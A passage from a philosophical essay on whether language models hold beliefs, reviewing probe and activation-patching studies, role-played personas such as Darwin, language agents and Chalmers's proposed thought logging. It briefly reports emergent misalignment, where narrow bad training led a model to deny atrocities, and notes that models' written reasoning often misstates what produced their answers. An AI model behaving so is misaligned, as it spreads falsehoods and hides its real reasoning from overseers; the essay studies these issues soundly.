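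The experiment also bears on Ramsey and colleagues' argument. Changing selected connections produced fragments of a belief, while training that could change the whole network produced states that guided many kinds of behaviour. This suggests that a belief can guide behaviour without having its own location in the network. The experiment doesn't settle whether such a belief can act separately from the others, as Clouseau's must.

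### Playing Darwin

A language model will also assert falsehoods because someone has asked it to play a part. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model that plays Darwin and says light travels through an invisible aether represents that claim as true.

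They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them typical people of an era. For each persona they wrote 120 statements that are false but that the person would probably have believed, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They induced the personas in four ways:

- a prompt that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life
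- training on 300 answers written in character
- a longer procedure called Open Character Training, in which the model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and then from descriptions of itself as that character

For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on many other subjects.

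Sturgeon and colleagues set the probe's scale so that 0 was the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. In another test they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The larger of their two main models, with 70 billion connections, gave these results:

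| Training | Shift in probe reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For emergent misalignment, the shift is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two figures cover 390 statements on 13 kinds of topic. Prompts and biographical facts also changed what the model said without changing the probe's readings much.

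After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. When challenged, though, it often withdrew the character's false beliefs while still speaking in character. An actor playing Darwin might do the same if asked whether the aether really exists. The model didn't give way to every challenge, since it defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted.

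The results of Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The model defended the character's false beliefs slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but the probe's reading moved less than half as far. The model also denied facts unknown in the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. An interpretationist could say that the model had come to believe much of what Darwin believed, since assuming this now predicts its behaviour well. A realist who trusts the probe would say that the model had learned to defend claims it still represented as closer to false than true.

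I don't think the probe is good enough to decide between them. The character's false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale after training on 300 answers, but training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start. Claims that educated people once made in books are more plausible, and probably more common in text, than claims nobody ever made. The probe may therefore have been responding partly to likelihood, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

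The probe's readings are somewhat related to behaviour, though. Among statements that the personas would have believed, the model defended about 7% of those with readings one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The average correlation was a modest 0.21.

Slocum's prompts moved a standard probe much more than Sturgeon's did. The two teams measured the effect differently, but they also used different kinds of prompt. Slocum's presented a claim as fact, with supporting detail, while Sturgeon's asked the model to speak as someone else. We would expect the same difference in people, because they often believe what they read in a textbook but seldom believe the lines they speak in a play.

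### Paris or New York

A probe trained on true and false statements has difficulty finding a false belief, because researchers have used truth as their guide to what the model believes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for whatever guides the model's answer. The researchers told two models, for instance, that according to some source the capital of France is New York, then asked them for the capital of France. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

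At each step of this reasoning, the researchers copied the model's internal activity into a separate run of the same model, at the position of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the copied activity. If they found Paris in 60 of 100 such copies and New York in 20, the difference, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, would measure how much Paris dominated.

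With no misleading claim, the typical difference was 0.61 for Meta's Llama and 0.45 for Google's Gemma. When the prompt stated a false answer as fact, the difference fell to 0.21 for Llama and −0.35 for Gemma, which means the false answer was stronger than the true one in Gemma. The difference fell further when the prompt attributed the false answer to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post. Merely mentioning the false answer, as in "New York is a city", lowered the difference only to 0.49 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma. The measure therefore responds partly to which words appear in the prompt, but much more to what the prompt asserts.

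The researchers then strengthened the activity linked to the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, even if the model would still have given its original answer. The result shows that the activity affects the model's preference, but not that strengthening it would usually change the answer.

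They also tested whether the models could track this activity. They scored how strongly each answer was present as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and showed the models 30 examples labelled with these scores, without explaining what they meant. On factual questions, the models then scored new cases correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. When the researchers inserted activity linked to the false answer, Gemma gave that answer a 3 in 47% of cases instead of 17%, although the prompt was the same. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Llama did hardly better than chance.

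Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call representations such as Paris and New York beliefs, but a city can't be true or false, as a belief can. A model might represent Paris because it treats Paris as the capital, or because it is explaining why Paris is the wrong answer. They reduced this problem by averaging over all of the model's reasoning, and in these questions the dominant city was usually the one the model chose. The study is therefore good evidence that the representations meet the standard of use, but it doesn't show that the model contains a state whose content is that Paris is the capital of France.

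### Beliefs written in English

Some AI systems have states whose content anyone can read. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, plans and goals as English sentences. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and revised its plans to include their suggestions.

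Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet Fodor's three conditions for positing beliefs. The stored sentences can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and they do so in roughly the way common sense expects of beliefs and desires. They add that the agents have a language of thought, which is English.

These agents also come close to the propositional modularity that Ramsey and colleagues couldn't find in their network. We can delete the sentence saying that a resident has accepted an invitation without changing any other sentence. The program selects only some memories when the agent makes a plan, so if Clouseau were such an agent, we could check whether the sentence about the hotel was among them. If both sentences were there, we would still have to find out which one had affected the language model's conclusion.

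That last step shows how much the argument relies on the language model. Fodor's inner symbols have their effects because of their form, whereas the agent's sentences have theirs because a language model processes them much as it would any other text. The sentences resemble notes in a diary, and they leave out much of what the agent takes for granted. It can plan for Valentine's Day without a stored sentence saying that people give parties in the evening. If that assumption is a belief, it is in the model's connections, and we still need a way to find it there.

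Not every theory of belief would count even the stored sentences as beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in a scientific theory of human thought. The agents might have no beliefs by that definition, because they are so unlike us inside. Lewis's definition uses everyday platitudes instead, and the agents would fit it well because their designers built them to follow those platitudes.

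### A log of attitudes

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a method that would take a full description of an AI system's internal workings, and of its surroundings where they matter, and list the system's attitudes over time. It would do for a whole system what these agents' files do for a few memories. A chess program's log might record that it has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then has the goal of making that move, and makes it. Researchers can know almost as much about a neural network as Lewis's interpreter knew about Karl, though nobody can know that much about a real person.

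No current method comes close to doing this. A probe usually tests for one proposition that researchers chose in advance, and they need to know the right answers to train it. Other methods find millions of patterns of activity that correspond to topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts doesn't reveal the proposition, because the same concepts are active in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition doesn't reveal the system's attitude to it either, since a system might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Hardly any work so far has tried to detect goals. The reasoning that many models write out isn't a reliable log, because it often misstates or omits what led to the answer.

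Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by training one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Combining the probes' outputs gave propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method covers only a small range of simple facts, but it doesn't need a new probe for each proposition.

A complete log would also be endless, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese, and so on. Chalmers suggests recording only judgements that are active at the time, or those that matter most. In a neural network, he places active judgements in momentary activity and lasting beliefs in the connections. That would answer part of Ramsey and colleagues' objection, because activity would no longer have to last for years to count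 as a thought. But a lasting belief would still have to be some feature of connections that also hold thousands of other beliefs.

Chalmers would let the log use words other than "belief". He accepts the Churchlands' point that belief and desire are crude categories, and he thinks researchers may have to engineer better ones. These might include map-like representations of the world, which no sentence captures well. He also suggests the broader notion of "generalized propositional attitudes", which would cover a thermostat's reading and setting without implying that the thermostat has a mind. But he doubts that anyone could explain people or AI systems well without something like goals and models of the world.

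Lewis also thinks that believing and desiring partly consist in doing what one believes will bring about what one wants. An engineered successor that kept this rule would still separate what a system takes to be the case from what it aims at, so by his standard it would probably be a revised notion of belief. Churchland's view would be better supported if the most useful entries in a log combined the two. For instance, an entry might record a single state that both registers a door as shut and starts the system opening it, with no separate judgement that the door is shut that the system could use for anything else.
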